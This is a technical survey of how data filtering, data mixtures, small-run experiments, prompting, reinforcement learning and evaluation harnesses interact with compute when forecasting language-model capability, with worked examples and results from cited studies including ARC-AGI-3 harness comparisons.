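They trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each version for many different lengths of time, and measured the loss on three cleaner collections of text. The unfiltered sample gave the worst results at low compute but the best at high compute, with a loss of 3.37 for the 1-billion-parameter model. This reversal appeared in models with 330 million parameters or more, and came earlier in training for bigger models. For the smallest model, four of the five filters still looked better than no filtering after 100 billion tokens of training, and the loss curves showed no sign of crossing.

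The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, a very small training set for any of these models, so Mohri and colleagues repeated that comparison with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline text. The unfiltered sample still performed better with a large enough model and enough training.

Apart from repetition, model size seems to matter because a small model has to spend some of its limited capacity on junk, while a large one can learn the junk separately without disturbing the rest. Mohri and colleagues tested this by adding strings of random letters to the sample, which hurt the 15-million-parameter model but did less damage as models grew. They also added extra web documents with the words in random order, which still show which words tend to occur together. With the 330-million-parameter model, every amount of shuffled text except the largest (eight times the original sample) gave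 a lower loss than the original sample alone after about 11 billion tokens of training.

This tolerance has limits. The shuffled text did not improve predictions of a document's first word, since at that point a model can't tell whether the document is shuffled. Mohri and colleagues also expect false statements to do lasting harm if they look just like true ones. They think such text is fairly rare, because in a brief check of web pages about exam topics, a language model found at least ten times as many pages supporting the correct answer as contradicting it. Their tests don't cover filters that remove dangerous knowledge, which serve a different purpose.

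To test whether the result would hold for the whole web, Mohri and colleagues compared the unfiltered text with RefinedWeb on samples of up to 10 billion tokens, using models of up to 7 billion parameters. For each sample size and model size, they looked for the number of passes the unfiltered sample needed to beat the best loss that the filtered text could reach with any amount of training. With a 1-billion-parameter model, this took about one pass over a sample of 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten passes over 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes. With an 80-million-parameter model, the unfiltered text did not beat the filtered text's best loss on the largest sample.

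Repetition alone can't explain this pattern. In the invented example, the raw pool overtakes the best possible filtered result after 7.7 passes, whatever the size of the pool. In the real runs, the number of passes needed to overtake it rose tenfold as the sample grew 15-fold, so a developer with more text also needs a bigger model before the filter stops being useful.

For the full archive of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict a crossing at around 10^30 FLOP. They estimated this in two ways, by assuming 600 tokens per parameter and by assuming four passes over the text. Both methods give about the same compute but imply very different models. If compute is six times parameters times tokens, the first assumption implies about 17 trillion parameters and more than 40 passes over the text, while the second implies about 170 trillion parameters.

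The prediction also extrapolates from samples 24,000 times smaller than the archive, so it's a rough estimate at best. The experiments leave out mixture-of-experts models, synthetic text and all training after pretraining, any of which could move the crossing. The prediction implies that filtering is still worthwhile today. Mohri and colleagues put the largest current pretraining runs near 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 2,000 times below the crossing, and cite a forecast that runs will reach 10^29 by 2030.

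### Does the best mixture change with scale?

Developers can change the mixture without running short of text if every source is large enough. Shukor and colleagues assume this in their two laws, so any interaction they find has a different cause. Let h1 to hk be the shares of k sources, which add up to 1. The additive law is

L = E + 1/(C1 × h1^γ1 + … + Ck × hk^γk) + A/N^α + B/D^β

As noted earlier, this law gives the same best mixture at every scale. The joint law replaces the constants A and B with functions of the mixture:

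A(h) = (a1 × h1 + … + ak × hk)^γA

B(h) = (b1 × h1 + … + bk × hk)^γB

In a small run, the terms containing A(h) and B(h) are large, so the best mixture depends partly on them. As N and D grow, these terms shrink towards zero, and the best mixture approaches the one that minimises the second term alone.

Shukor and colleagues fitted both laws to small models and predicted the losses of larger ones. The average errors, as a percentage of the measured loss, were:

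| Training data | Additive law | Joint law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text from seven sources | 1.39 | 1.30 |
| Text from four sources (a different collection) | 1.26 | 0.90 |
| Text, captioned images, and documents that mix text and images | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Four collections of captioned images | 2.55 | 2.21 |

The joint law has a lower average error in every row, but in the first row this depends on Wikipedia. Without Wikipedia, the averages would be 0.89% for the additive law and 1.17% for the joint one. The only other source of the seven on which the joint law was better was arXiv papers. In the second row, the joint law predicted better on all four sources. It also did better when the experiment used a more realistic learning-rate schedule, with an average error of 0.54% against 0.76%. Mixture and scale probably interact, but the effect is small enough that a law without it predicts almost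 as well.

The effect on the best mixture was similarly modest in practice. For the data that combined text and images, the joint law implied that documents mixing the two should get a smaller share as the number of training tokens grows, and that larger models should get more pure text. Shukor and colleagues plot these shifts without giving percentages. They then trained models of up to 8 billion parameters using the best mixture from each law. The models did about equally well with the joint law's mixtures, which differed by model size, as with the additive law's single mixture for all sizes.

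The developer's goal for the model had a much bigger effect on the best mixture. Using the additive law, Shukor and colleagues calculated one mixture to minimize the average loss on all seven text sources and another to minimize the loss on OpenHermes, a small, high-quality dataset often used in fine-tuning. General web text from Common Crawl made up 12% of the first mixture and 37% of the second, while Wikipedia's share fell from 17% to zero (they set it to 1% by hand). Models with 7 billion parameters trained on the two mixtures scored 32% and 37%, respectively, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The gain from better data therefore depends on the test, as the gain from elicitation does.

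### How often do small runs pick the right data?

Developers usually need to know which of several datasets will be best for a large model, and rarely the exact value of each. Small experiments can predict the best dataset fairly well. To measure how well, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models in *DataDecide*, one for each combination of 25 datasets, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds, which set a model's starting parameters and the order of its data. Every model trained on 100 tokens per parameter. For each pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that gave better benchmark scores in a small model also did so at 1 billion parameters.

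The ranking of datasets at 150 million parameters was right for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. A model of that size takes only about 2% as much compute as the larger models. The 25 datasets form 300 pairs, so the ranking was wrong for about 60 of them.

Not all of these were real reversals. Suppose one dataset is truly one point better than another at both sizes, and the score of a single run has a standard deviation of one point. Comparing one small run on each dataset would then pick the wrong one 24% of the time, even though the curves never cross. Magnusson and colleagues found even larger standard deviations at 1 billion parameters, as high as two points for some datasets on most benchmarks. They infer from the 80% that there are relatively few crossings, but they also report that the curves they observed cross frequently and that it is hard to tell true crossings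 from noise. So although 20% of the rankings disagree, the share that truly reverse is unknown.

Better measurement removed some of the disagreements. Small models fail nearly every problem on the programming tests HumanEval and MBPP, so their scores are almost no help in judging which dataset is better. When Magnusson and colleagues measured the probability that a small model gave to the correct answer, the share of correct choices between datasets on these tests rose from near chance to about 80%. The same change didn't help on two mathematics tests. The team also tried eight ways of extrapolating each dataset's curve from several model sizes. None gave better choices than ranking the datasets by their results at one small size with the same compute, although extrapolation can in principle predict a crossing that a single small size would miss.

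Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, found similar consistency in the loss. They trained models of 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten datasets and tested them on six others. Across the ten datasets, the losses of the 57-million-parameter models, which used 175 times less compute than the largest models, correlated strongly with the largest models' losses on most tests. The correlation could be high even when the small model's answers were no better than random guesses. With 370 times less compute, the correlation remained high on four tests but was weaker on the question-answering sets SQuAD and TriviaQA.

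Choosing individual documents was more sensitive to scale than comparing whole datasets. Khaddaj and colleagues used small models to estimate which documents would help a 760-million-parameter model, then trained that model on the selected text. The benefit started to fall once the small model's compute dropped to about a quarter of the large model's, though even the smallest model they tried gave a much better selection than chance.

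These results are consistent with the reversals from filtering, because both studies kept the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed and neither tested training for longer and longer on a limited pool. They are good evidence that data rankings are stable under ordinary scaling up to about a billion parameters, but much weaker evidence that a small run's ranking will hold when the large run has to repeat the better dataset dozens of times.

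### A stable ranking with a changing gain

A forecaster who wants to include data quality in effective compute needs the size of the gain, and a high rank agreement or correlation reveals very little about that. Consider three invented datasets and two training runs, one with 100 times the compute of the other:

| Dataset | Loss, small run | Loss, large run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4.0 | 3.00 |
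| B | 3.8 | 2.96 |
| C | 3.6 | 2.92 |

The ranking is the same at both scales and the correlation is 1, yet C's advantage over A shrinks from 0.4 to 0.08. Correlation doesn't change when all the gaps between values shrink by the same factor.

The compute-equivalent gain changes too. If the irreducible loss is 2, then A's reducible loss falls from 2 to 1 over the hundredfold increase in compute. Assuming a power law, a developer using A would need 4.4 times the compute to match C in the small run, but only 1.7 times in the large one. Someone who measured the gain in the small run and multiplied it into a forecast for the large run would overstate the effect of better data by a factor of 2.5, even though they would have chosen the right dataset based on the small run.

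The gain can also grow while the ranking stays the same, as in the earlier table for the additive mixture law, where it rose from 2.4 to 100. And a ranking that holds over one range may not hold beyond it. In the filtering example, experiments at 100 billion, 1 trillion and 4 trillion tokens would all favour the filtered text. The only warning of the reversal at 7.6 trillion would be the fall in the gain from 4.0 to 1.8.

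## Does elicitation help every model equally?

In experiments, the gain from elicitation depends heavily on the model. A prompt that does nothing for a small model can triple the score of a larger one, and a very long training run can make a model benefit less from fine-tuning. Forecasters who include elicitation in effective compute have to give it a multiplier, and using the same one for every model is convenient but ignores these differences.

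### Elicitation as a multiple of compute

In 2023, Davidson and colleagues estimated compute-equivalent gains from published results rather than new experiments of their own. They looked for cases where a model with some improvement beat a larger model without it. The ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's is then a lower bound on the compute-equivalent gain, because the improvement more than made up for the difference.

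One of their cases is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a question-answering system, a translator and a calendar. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about time. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so they equate the gain from fine-tuning to a more than 20-fold increase in training compute. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much compute as the original training. On another set of question-answering tests, the larger model that Toolformer beat was OPT, which took only seven times as much compute to train, so the lower bound on the gain there is about seven.

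Another case is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to work through a problem step by step before answering. It needs no fine-tuning, and the gain was above 9 on many benchmarks, but each answer took about ten times as much computation.

Even the lower bounds are rough. The gain is defined by comparison with models that divide their compute well between size and data, but GPT-3 was trained on too little data for its size, only about two tokens per parameter. A model with a better balance could have matched it with less compute, so Toolformer's true gain may be below 20. Davidson and colleagues say they don't have high confidence in any single estimate.

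Multiplying these gains would probably give a misleading total. Tools and chain of thought would give 20 × 9 = 180, and adding LATS, an agent program that plans, tries solutions and learns from its mistakes, would raise that to more than 1,800, since its gain was above 10. But the gain of 20 from tools was measured on tests of facts, sums and dates, while the gain from LATS was measured on programming problems, where a calendar is unlikely to help. LATS also already reasons in steps as it plans, so part of its gain probably overlaps with the gain from chain of thought. The gains also came from models of different sizes.

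Davidson and colleagues don't endorse this multiplication, and they note that many of the methods start to work only when models are large enough. They do expect researchers to keep combining methods, and they give one example. Fine-tuning a model on carefully cleaned scientific text gave a gain above 67 on mathematics benchmarks. When the model also generated many solutions and submitted the most common answer, the gain on two such benchmarks was above 2,000. Dividing one number by the other doesn't show how much the voting added, because both are lower bounds and the gain from the text alone could have been far above 67. On science and engineering benchmarks, the gain was about 5 from the text alone and above 6 with voting.

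A compute-equivalent gain also leaves out the compute needed to run the model. Suppose a model takes 10^25 FLOP to train and 10^15 FLOP per answer (both figures are invented). A certain prompt improves it as much as training with nine times the compute would, but makes each answer take ten times as much compute. If model size grows with the square root of training compute, the larger training run would instead produce a model three times the size, which would use three times as much compute per answer. The prompt saves 8 × 10^25 FLOP in training but uses an extra 7 × 10^15 FLOP per answer, so it takes less compute overall until the model has given about 11 billion answers. Two developers with the same model could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the ninefold gain is worth having.

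### Prompts that need a capable model

The chain-of-thought experiments showed a dependence on model size from the start. Jason Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models a few solved examples before each question, either with or without the steps that led to the answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, three sizes of Google's PaLM model scored as follows:

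| Parameters | Examples without steps | Examples with steps | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% | 0.8 |
| 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% | 3.1 |
| 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% | 3.2 |

Between the two larger models, the gain nearly doubles in percentage points but hardly changes as a ratio. Those two results alone suggest that model size and prompting multiply, but the smallest model doesn't fit the pattern. Its score fell slightly, by an amount within the noise for a test of about 1,300 problems, whereas a threefold gain would have raised it to nearly 15%. Wei and colleagues found that small models often wrote fluent reasoning that made no sense.

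The compute-equivalent gain varies even more across models. With the steps, the 62-billion-parameter model beat the 540-billion-parameter model without them. The two had trained on about the same amount of text, so the larger model had used roughly nine times as much compute, and the prompt improved the smaller model by more than a ninefold increase in compute would have. The same prompt gave the 8-billion-parameter model no compute-equivalent gain.

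At the other end, models that learned to reason during training gain little from a prompt that asks them to reason. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested this on difficult science questions in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the scores of OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini by about 3 percentage points and lowered the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash by about 3, while the answers took 20–80% longer. Developers have moved the gain from chain of thought out of the prompt and into training, so a forecaster who multiplies by both a training gain and a prompting gain counts it twice.

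The benefit of this prompt was close to zero for small models, large for big models of the 2022 type, and small again for models trained to reason. Neither a constant multiplier nor one that simply grows with compute fits this pattern.

### Reinforcement learning needs some successes

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers depends on the base model (the model before this stage of training) more directly, because the model learns from its own attempts. In a common version, the model tries each problem several times, and training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely in future. If every attempt fails, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from that problem. The same happens if every attempt succeeds. With 16 independent attempts per problem, the chance of getting a useful mixture is:

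| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that the 16 attempts include both successes and failures |
| --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 0.16% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 50% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 15% |

In the top rows, the number of useful problems is almost proportional to the success rate. A model that succeeds a tenth as often needs about ten times as many attempts to learn from the same number of problems. Multiplying the factors describes these rows fairly well, since a developer can make up for a weaker base model with more computation. The description fails once most problems are useful, because a better base model then adds little. It fails completely for a model that never succeeds. Developers can partly avoid this by choosing easier problems, but then the model practises easier tasks.

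A base model's existing habits, as well as its size, affect how much it gains from reinforcement learning. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi et al., 2025) compared two models with about 3 billion parameters each, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family. Both received the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. Before this training, Qwen already tended to check its work and back out of dead ends, habits that Llama mostly lacked. When Llama was first trained on examples of these habits, it caught up with Qwen, even when the examples ended in wrong answers. A forecast based on model size would have missed both the gap and the fact that a little extra training could close it.

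Some of the gain from training with rewards may come from abilities that the base model already has. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with random rewards. Its score on a mathematics benchmark rose by about 21 points, compared with about 29 points when the rewards went to correct answers. Random rewards did little for Llama models or for OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so Qwen can't have got most of its gain by learning which answers were right. However, the large gain was in one family of models on one kind of problem, and Qwen may have seen similar problems in its original training.

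Forethought reports that small models stop improving under reinforcement learning at a much lower level than larger models with longer training. It considers the evidence that the gain grows with scale suggestive rather than conclusive, and says a clean experiment would be hard because reinforcement learning follows many other training stages, any of which could affect the result. The main benefit may also be on problems unlike those the model trained on, and nobody has proposed a clear way to measure that. The comparison between Qwen and Llama has the first problem, because the two models differ in their training text and much else.

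### When more pretraining reduces the later gain

Longer initial training seems to reduce how much a model of fixed size gains from later training. So even if larger models always gained more from later training, forecasters couldn't count on more compute to increase those gains, because a developer might spend it on longer initial training instead of a larger model.

Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, measured this in more than 450 training runs. They trained base models on general web text and then continued in one of two ways. Some models went on to a large collection of computer code or mathematics. Others grew, by gaining copies of their existing layers or by having each layer widened, and continued on the original kind of text. With D1 tokens in the first stage and D2 in the second, the final loss followed

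L = A × D1^(−α1) × D2^(−α2 + α3 × log D1) + E

where A, E and the α's are positive constants. If α3 were zero, the reducible loss would be a pure product, as in Zhang and colleagues' fine-tuning law. Because α3 is positive, the exponent on D2 gets weaker as D1 grows. Suppose the exponent has a size of 0.20 after 10 billion tokens of first-stage training and 0.15 after 100 billion (invented numbers). Ten times the second-stage text would then remove 37% of the reducible loss for the first model and 29% for the second.

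To compare this law with others, Liew and Kato left out one run at a time and predicted it from the rest. For a base model with 100 million parameters, the typical errors, in thousandths of a unit of loss, were:

| Second stage | Product with interaction | Pure product | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | 1.6 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| Code, with some of the original text mixed in | 1.0 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| Mathematics | 1.7 | 3.1 | 7.4 |
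| Model doubled by widening | 2.8 | 4.8 | 9.9 |
| Model doubled by copying layers | 2.8 | 7.8 | 10.3 |
| Model quadrupled by copying layers | 2.2 | 6.6 | 8.9 |

The interaction matters least for code, where the pure product was already close, and most for models grown by copying layers. Liew and Kato also tried a hybrid formula with as many constants as theirs but no interaction. Its errors were about the same as the pure product's, so the extra constant doesn't explain their formula's advantage.

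Rearranging the law shows that the exponent on D1 is −α1 + α3 × log D2, so first-stage training matters less as the second stage gets longer. When log D2 equals α1/α3, it doesn't matter at all. Beyond that point, the formula implies that a longer first stage makes the final model worse. The measured curves do draw closer together as D2 grows, while the other formulas keep them nearly parallel. But the reversal is an extrapolation, because a longer first stage still gave a lower final loss in these experiments, and Liew and Kato acknowledge that the law has limits for extremely large numbers of tokens. They use the law to advise developers on when to give up on an old model and train a new one from scratch.

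They suggest that earlier fine-tuning studies, including one by Zhang and colleagues, missed the interaction because they used too few tokens. Their own experiments don't cover instruction tuning, the short round of fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests. Instruction tuning typically uses millions of tokens or fewer, while their second stages used billions.

There is evidence that more pretraining can make a model worse after instruction tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer and colleagues (2025) compared versions of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. After the same kind of instruction tuning, the version with 30% more training scored over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks. They found that long training makes a model's parameters more sensitive, so later changes to them do more damage. A forecaster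 using effective compute would have multiplied the extra 30% by the same fine-tuning gain and predicted a better model.

Both versions were trained on thousands of tokens per parameter, over a hundred times the Chinchilla ratio, so the result is weak evidence about models whose size and training data increase in proportion. It is more relevant to small models that developers train for a very long time to make them cheap to run, and users often fine-tune these models.

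### Trading training compute for inference compute

Board games provide the neatest evidence for a constant exchange rate. Andy Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained programs to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. A neural network suggests moves, and the program then searches through possible continuations. With ten times the training compute, a program could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search. Because 15^0.85 is about 10, playing strength depends on

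training compute × search compute^0.85

which is a product inside a further curve, just as effective compute requires. The trade ends when the program has no search left to cut.

For a language model, a simple way to use more inference compute is to try a problem repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and a checker recognises correct answers, the chance of solving the problem within n independent attempts is

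S = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has probability p of succeeding on each independent attempt, its probability S of succeeding at least once in n attempts satisfies −ln(1 − S) = n × (−ln(1 − p)). On this logarithmic scale, the number of attempts and the quality of the model multiply exactly. A model with p = 1% needs 69 attempts for an even chance of at least one success, and one with p = 10% needs about 7.

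This relation doesn't hold when problems differ in difficulty. Two models could each score 5% on a benchmark with one attempt per problem, but for different reasons. Model A has a 5% chance on every problem, while Model B always solves the same 5% of problems and never solves the rest. Spending compute on 100 attempts per problem raises A's score to 99.4%, about 20 times higher, but leaves B's at 5%. Real models fall between these extremes. To predict the gain from more attempts, a forecaster needs the success rate on each kind of problem, not just the average score.

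*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell et al., 2024) found this dependence on difficulty. On mathematics problems that a small model could sometimes solve, giving it more compute per answer could make it beat a model about 14 times as large for the same total compute. On the hardest problems, extra compute per answer helped little, and a larger model was the better use of compute. Asking the model to revise its answer worked well on easier problems, while harder ones needed more searching among different approaches.

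An exchange rate between training and inference compute therefore applies to a particular set of tasks. If a forecaster measures it on problems that today's models sometimes solve and then applies it to problems they never solve, the forecast will overestimate how much inference compute helps.

### One benchmark, several harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize foundation, consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Testing a language model on it requires a harness, the software that sends the model the state of the game, passes on its moves and determines what it can remember. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for one model with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and lets the model keep whatever notes it chooses. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning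 from one move to the next and uses compaction, which shortens a long history so that the model can continue.

The highest scores were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 2.7 |
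| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 5.6 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 2.5 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 1.8 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 1.7 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 1.6 |

Going from low to maximum effort adds 45 points with the Standard harness but less than 1 with the Provider Adapter. If the effects of harness and effort multiplied, maximum effort with the Provider Adapter would score 351%. Much of this overlap arises because scores can't exceed 100%, and converting them to log-odds doesn't settle how much. The sum test in log-odds gives −1.7 for low and maximum effort, which suggests overlap, but +1.3 for low and high effort, which suggests synergy. That difference comes almost entirely from the 1.3-point gap between 98.6% and 99.9%, so we can't tell from these results whether better memory and more reasoning replace or reinforce each other.

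With the Standard harness, the whole run cost less at maximum reasoning effort ($26,098) than with no reasoning effort ($49,791), perhaps because a model that plans well needs fewer moves. A forecaster who treated the effort setting as a measure of inference compute would rank these two runs in the wrong order.

The scoring rule adds another complication. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the benchmark at launch scored each level by dividing the human's number of moves by the model's and squaring the result, up to a maximum of 100%. If a model takes four times as many moves as the human, a harness that halves its moves raises the score from 6% to 25%. Halving them again raises it to 100%, and further reductions add nothing. Part of a harness's benefit may therefore come from reducing moves on levels the model could already finish.

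Other models have gained from similar changes, but it's hard to say whether they gained as much. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a test of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol on the benchmark's public games. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and compacting the history raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut output tokens by a factor of six.

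Astra gained more points than Sol, but its score grew by a smaller factor. At maximum effort, Astra's score rose by 36 points, a factor of 1.6, while Sol's rose by 25 points, a factor of 2.9. The tests also differed, because OpenAI tested Sol with its own software on the public games, while ARC Prize's results for Astra come from private games.

A proper two-by-two comparison would need Sol's score with the Provider Adapter on those same games, where it scored 7.8% with the Standard harness. Without that result, a forecaster could borrow Astra's gain at maximum effort in at least three ways:

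| Assumption | Predicted score for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- |
| Same ratio as Astra | 12% |
| Same gain in points | 44% |
| Same gain in log-odds | 78% |

Nothing in Astra's results favours one of these predictions. Sol's missing score also affects claims about progress between the two models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. That is a 13-fold difference, but Astra's score used the Provider Adapter and Sol's used the Standard harness. With the Standard harness for both, the difference is eightfold. With the Provider Adapter for both, it could be between about 1.3-fold and eightfold if one of the predictions in the table is right.

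The evidence for models from other companies is weaker still. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.16% for that Anthropic model. ARC Prize ran the test in July, at high effort only, before it introduced the Provider Adapter. The developers of Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, claim that the same model scored 99.95% with their own harness. If the two scores were comparable, Opus 5 would have gained about 70 points, nearly twice as much as Astra, but the higher score comes from the developers of the harness.

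Agno, which also makes agent software, reports runs on the public games with scores between about 50 and 100. The lowest scores come from a DeepSeek-V4-Flash run that stopped early and an Opus 5 run that hadn't finished, so they don't show that these models benefit less. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96% from a cold start. Sol has now scored 13%, 38% and 96% on the same public games with three different harnesses, so its "elicitation gain" relative to its lowest score is either 2.9 or 7.2, depending on the harness.

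A harness can also contain knowledge of a particular game. The Decoder describes tests with Duke University in which a handmade harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score to 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew, but the model scored 0% on an unfamiliar one. Assuming the same gain on all games would therefore be badly wrong. This is less of a concern for Astra's gain because keeping its reasoning and compacting its history are general features that contain no solutions.

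OpenAI and ARC Prize disagree about which harness gives the fairer result. OpenAI argues that every benchmark measures a model together with its settings, so testers should use the settings that its customers get. It trains its models to reason with their earlier reasoning still available, which may be why their scores fall so much without it. A model trained differently might lose less. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores use a standard approach without provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. It now publishes both results separately because it says the two harnesses serve different purposes. The Provider Adapter is the better guide to what customers will be able to do. ARC Prize needs a fixed harness to compare models, but a fixed harness can still favour models whose training suits it.

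## Do factorised models forecast well anyway?

A factorised forecast gives each factor its own growth rate and combines them. It can be accurate even when the formula is wrong, as long as all the factors keep growing at the same rates as before. At the frontier, compute, data and algorithms have mostly grown together. A formula that overstates the effect of compute understates the effect of algorithms, and the two errors cancel until one factor's growth rate changes.

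### How one invention can look like steady progress

Suppose an old algorithm gains 1 capability point with every tenfold increase in compute, while a newer one gains 1.5. Both score 10 at 10^22 FLOP, and frontier compute grows tenfold every two years. Developers adopt the newer algorithm in year 0 and invent nothing afterwards. (The numbers are invented.)

| Year | Frontier compute | Old algorithm | New algorithm | Gap |
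| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10^22 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 10^23 | 11 | 11.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 10^24 | 12 | 13 | 1 |
| 6 | 10^25 | 13 | 14.5 | 1.5 |

An analyst who uses the old slope attributes 0.5 points of capability a year to compute. Frontier capability rises by 0.75 points a year, so the analyst attributes the other 0.25 to algorithmic progress. On the old slope, gaining 0.25 points takes 10^0.25, or about 1.8, times as much compute. The analyst therefore reports that algorithms become 1.8 times as efficient every year, and this rate fits the whole history perfectly.

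If compute keeps growing at the same pace, the analyst correctly forecasts a score of 16 for year 8. If compute stops growing after year 6, the analyst still expects 15 in year 8, but the true score stays at 14.5 indefinitely. The same mistake makes the forecast too low if compute growth speeds up to tenfold every year, because the analyst expects a gain of 1.25 points a year when the true gain is 1.5.

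More years of frontier data wouldn't help. Let c be the base-10 logarithm of compute, t the time in years and g the yearly growth in c. The analyst's formula is

capability = constant + k × c + b × t

Along the historical path, c grows by g each year, so capability grows by k × g + b. Every pair of k and b that gives the same total fits equally well. With g = 0.5, for example, capability grows by 0.75 a year if the slope k is 1 and algorithmic progress b is 0.25, or if k is 1.5 and there is no algorithmic progress. An interaction is just as hard to identify. If the formula also contains c × t, that term adds a multiple of t² along the path, which looks like acceleration. The analyst could equally attribute the acceleration to a growing number of researchers.

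The correlation is weaker in real data, because developers use different amounts of compute at the same time. But it is still strong enough that Ho and colleagues list it as a limitation of their estimate of an eight-month halving time. When they pooled the ten formulas that best predicted results left out of the fit, the 95% interval for the halving time ran from 1.5 to 17.6 months. The two best formulas had almost identical errors on those results.

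They also divided the credit for past progress using Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over all the orders in which the factors could be added. Scaling received 60–95% and algorithms 5–40%, depending on the models compared. When factors interact, this method splits their joint effect between them, so a forecaster can't use the shares to work out what algorithms would have achieved without more compute.

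Epoch AI describes the mechanism in the worked example as one explanation for fast measured progress. Including their uncertainty, the published estimates it collected range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. They assume, among other things, that every laboratory has equally good algorithms on a given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that dropping this assumption could reduce one estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

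### Comparing models from one family

Developers often train models of several sizes with the same methods. Comparing models within such a family holds the algorithm roughly constant, which should make the effect of compute easier to isolate.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, does this with published benchmark scores. Because a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on others, a few summary numbers, called principal components, capture most of the differences between models. Within a family, each component follows

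component = α + β × log C

where C is training compute. The constant α measures how efficient the family is, and β how quickly it improves with compute. If β differs between families, compute interacts with the training method.

Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, point out that a family often has only three to five models, which is very little data for estimating its own α and β. For this reason, Ruan and colleagues mostly predicted how existing models would do on further benchmarks. Maia Polo and colleagues wanted to predict larger models before anyone trained them, so they let families differ in α but gave them all the same slopes:

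skill = α + β1 × log N + β2 × log D + β3 × log N × log D

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The score on each benchmark is a weighted sum of a few such skills, passed through an S-shaped curve. If β1 equals β2 and β3 is zero, model size and data affect skill only through compute. If β3 is positive, a tenfold increase in model size adds more skill when the model is trained on more text.

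Their evidence for including the interaction comes from two benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and BBH. The Pythia models, trained on relatively little text, barely improved with size, while the Qwen2 models, trained on much more, improved steeply. This suggests an interaction, but Qwen2 is also a newer family with different training data, so the comparison is confounded in the same way as the historical record. The Pythia models may also have been too weak for their improvement to show on these benchmarks.

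To test the formula, Maia Polo and colleagues fitted it to other families plus the smallest model of the family they wanted to predict. They then repeated the test with the two smallest models. The table gives the average errors, in percentage points, for Yi-1.5, a family of open models from the company 01.AI, on the older of two benchmark leaderboards:

| Formula | Smallest model known | Two smallest known |
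| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute only, one curve for all families | 11.0 | not tested |
| Compute only, adjusted to the family | 2.3 | 6.5 |
| Principal components predicted from compute | 3.5–5.3 | 8.8–10.9 |
| Size and tokens with interaction, separate for each benchmark | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Sloth with two skills | 2.2 | 2.1 |

For this family, knowing one model reduced the error much more than including the interaction did. It cut the compute-only formula's error from 11.0 to 2.3. The best formula with an interaction, a version of Sloth with three skills, had a slightly lower error of 1.7, but that improvement may not come from the interaction, since the formula also has a more flexible S-shaped curve. Results for other families varied, although Sloth often beat the alternatives.

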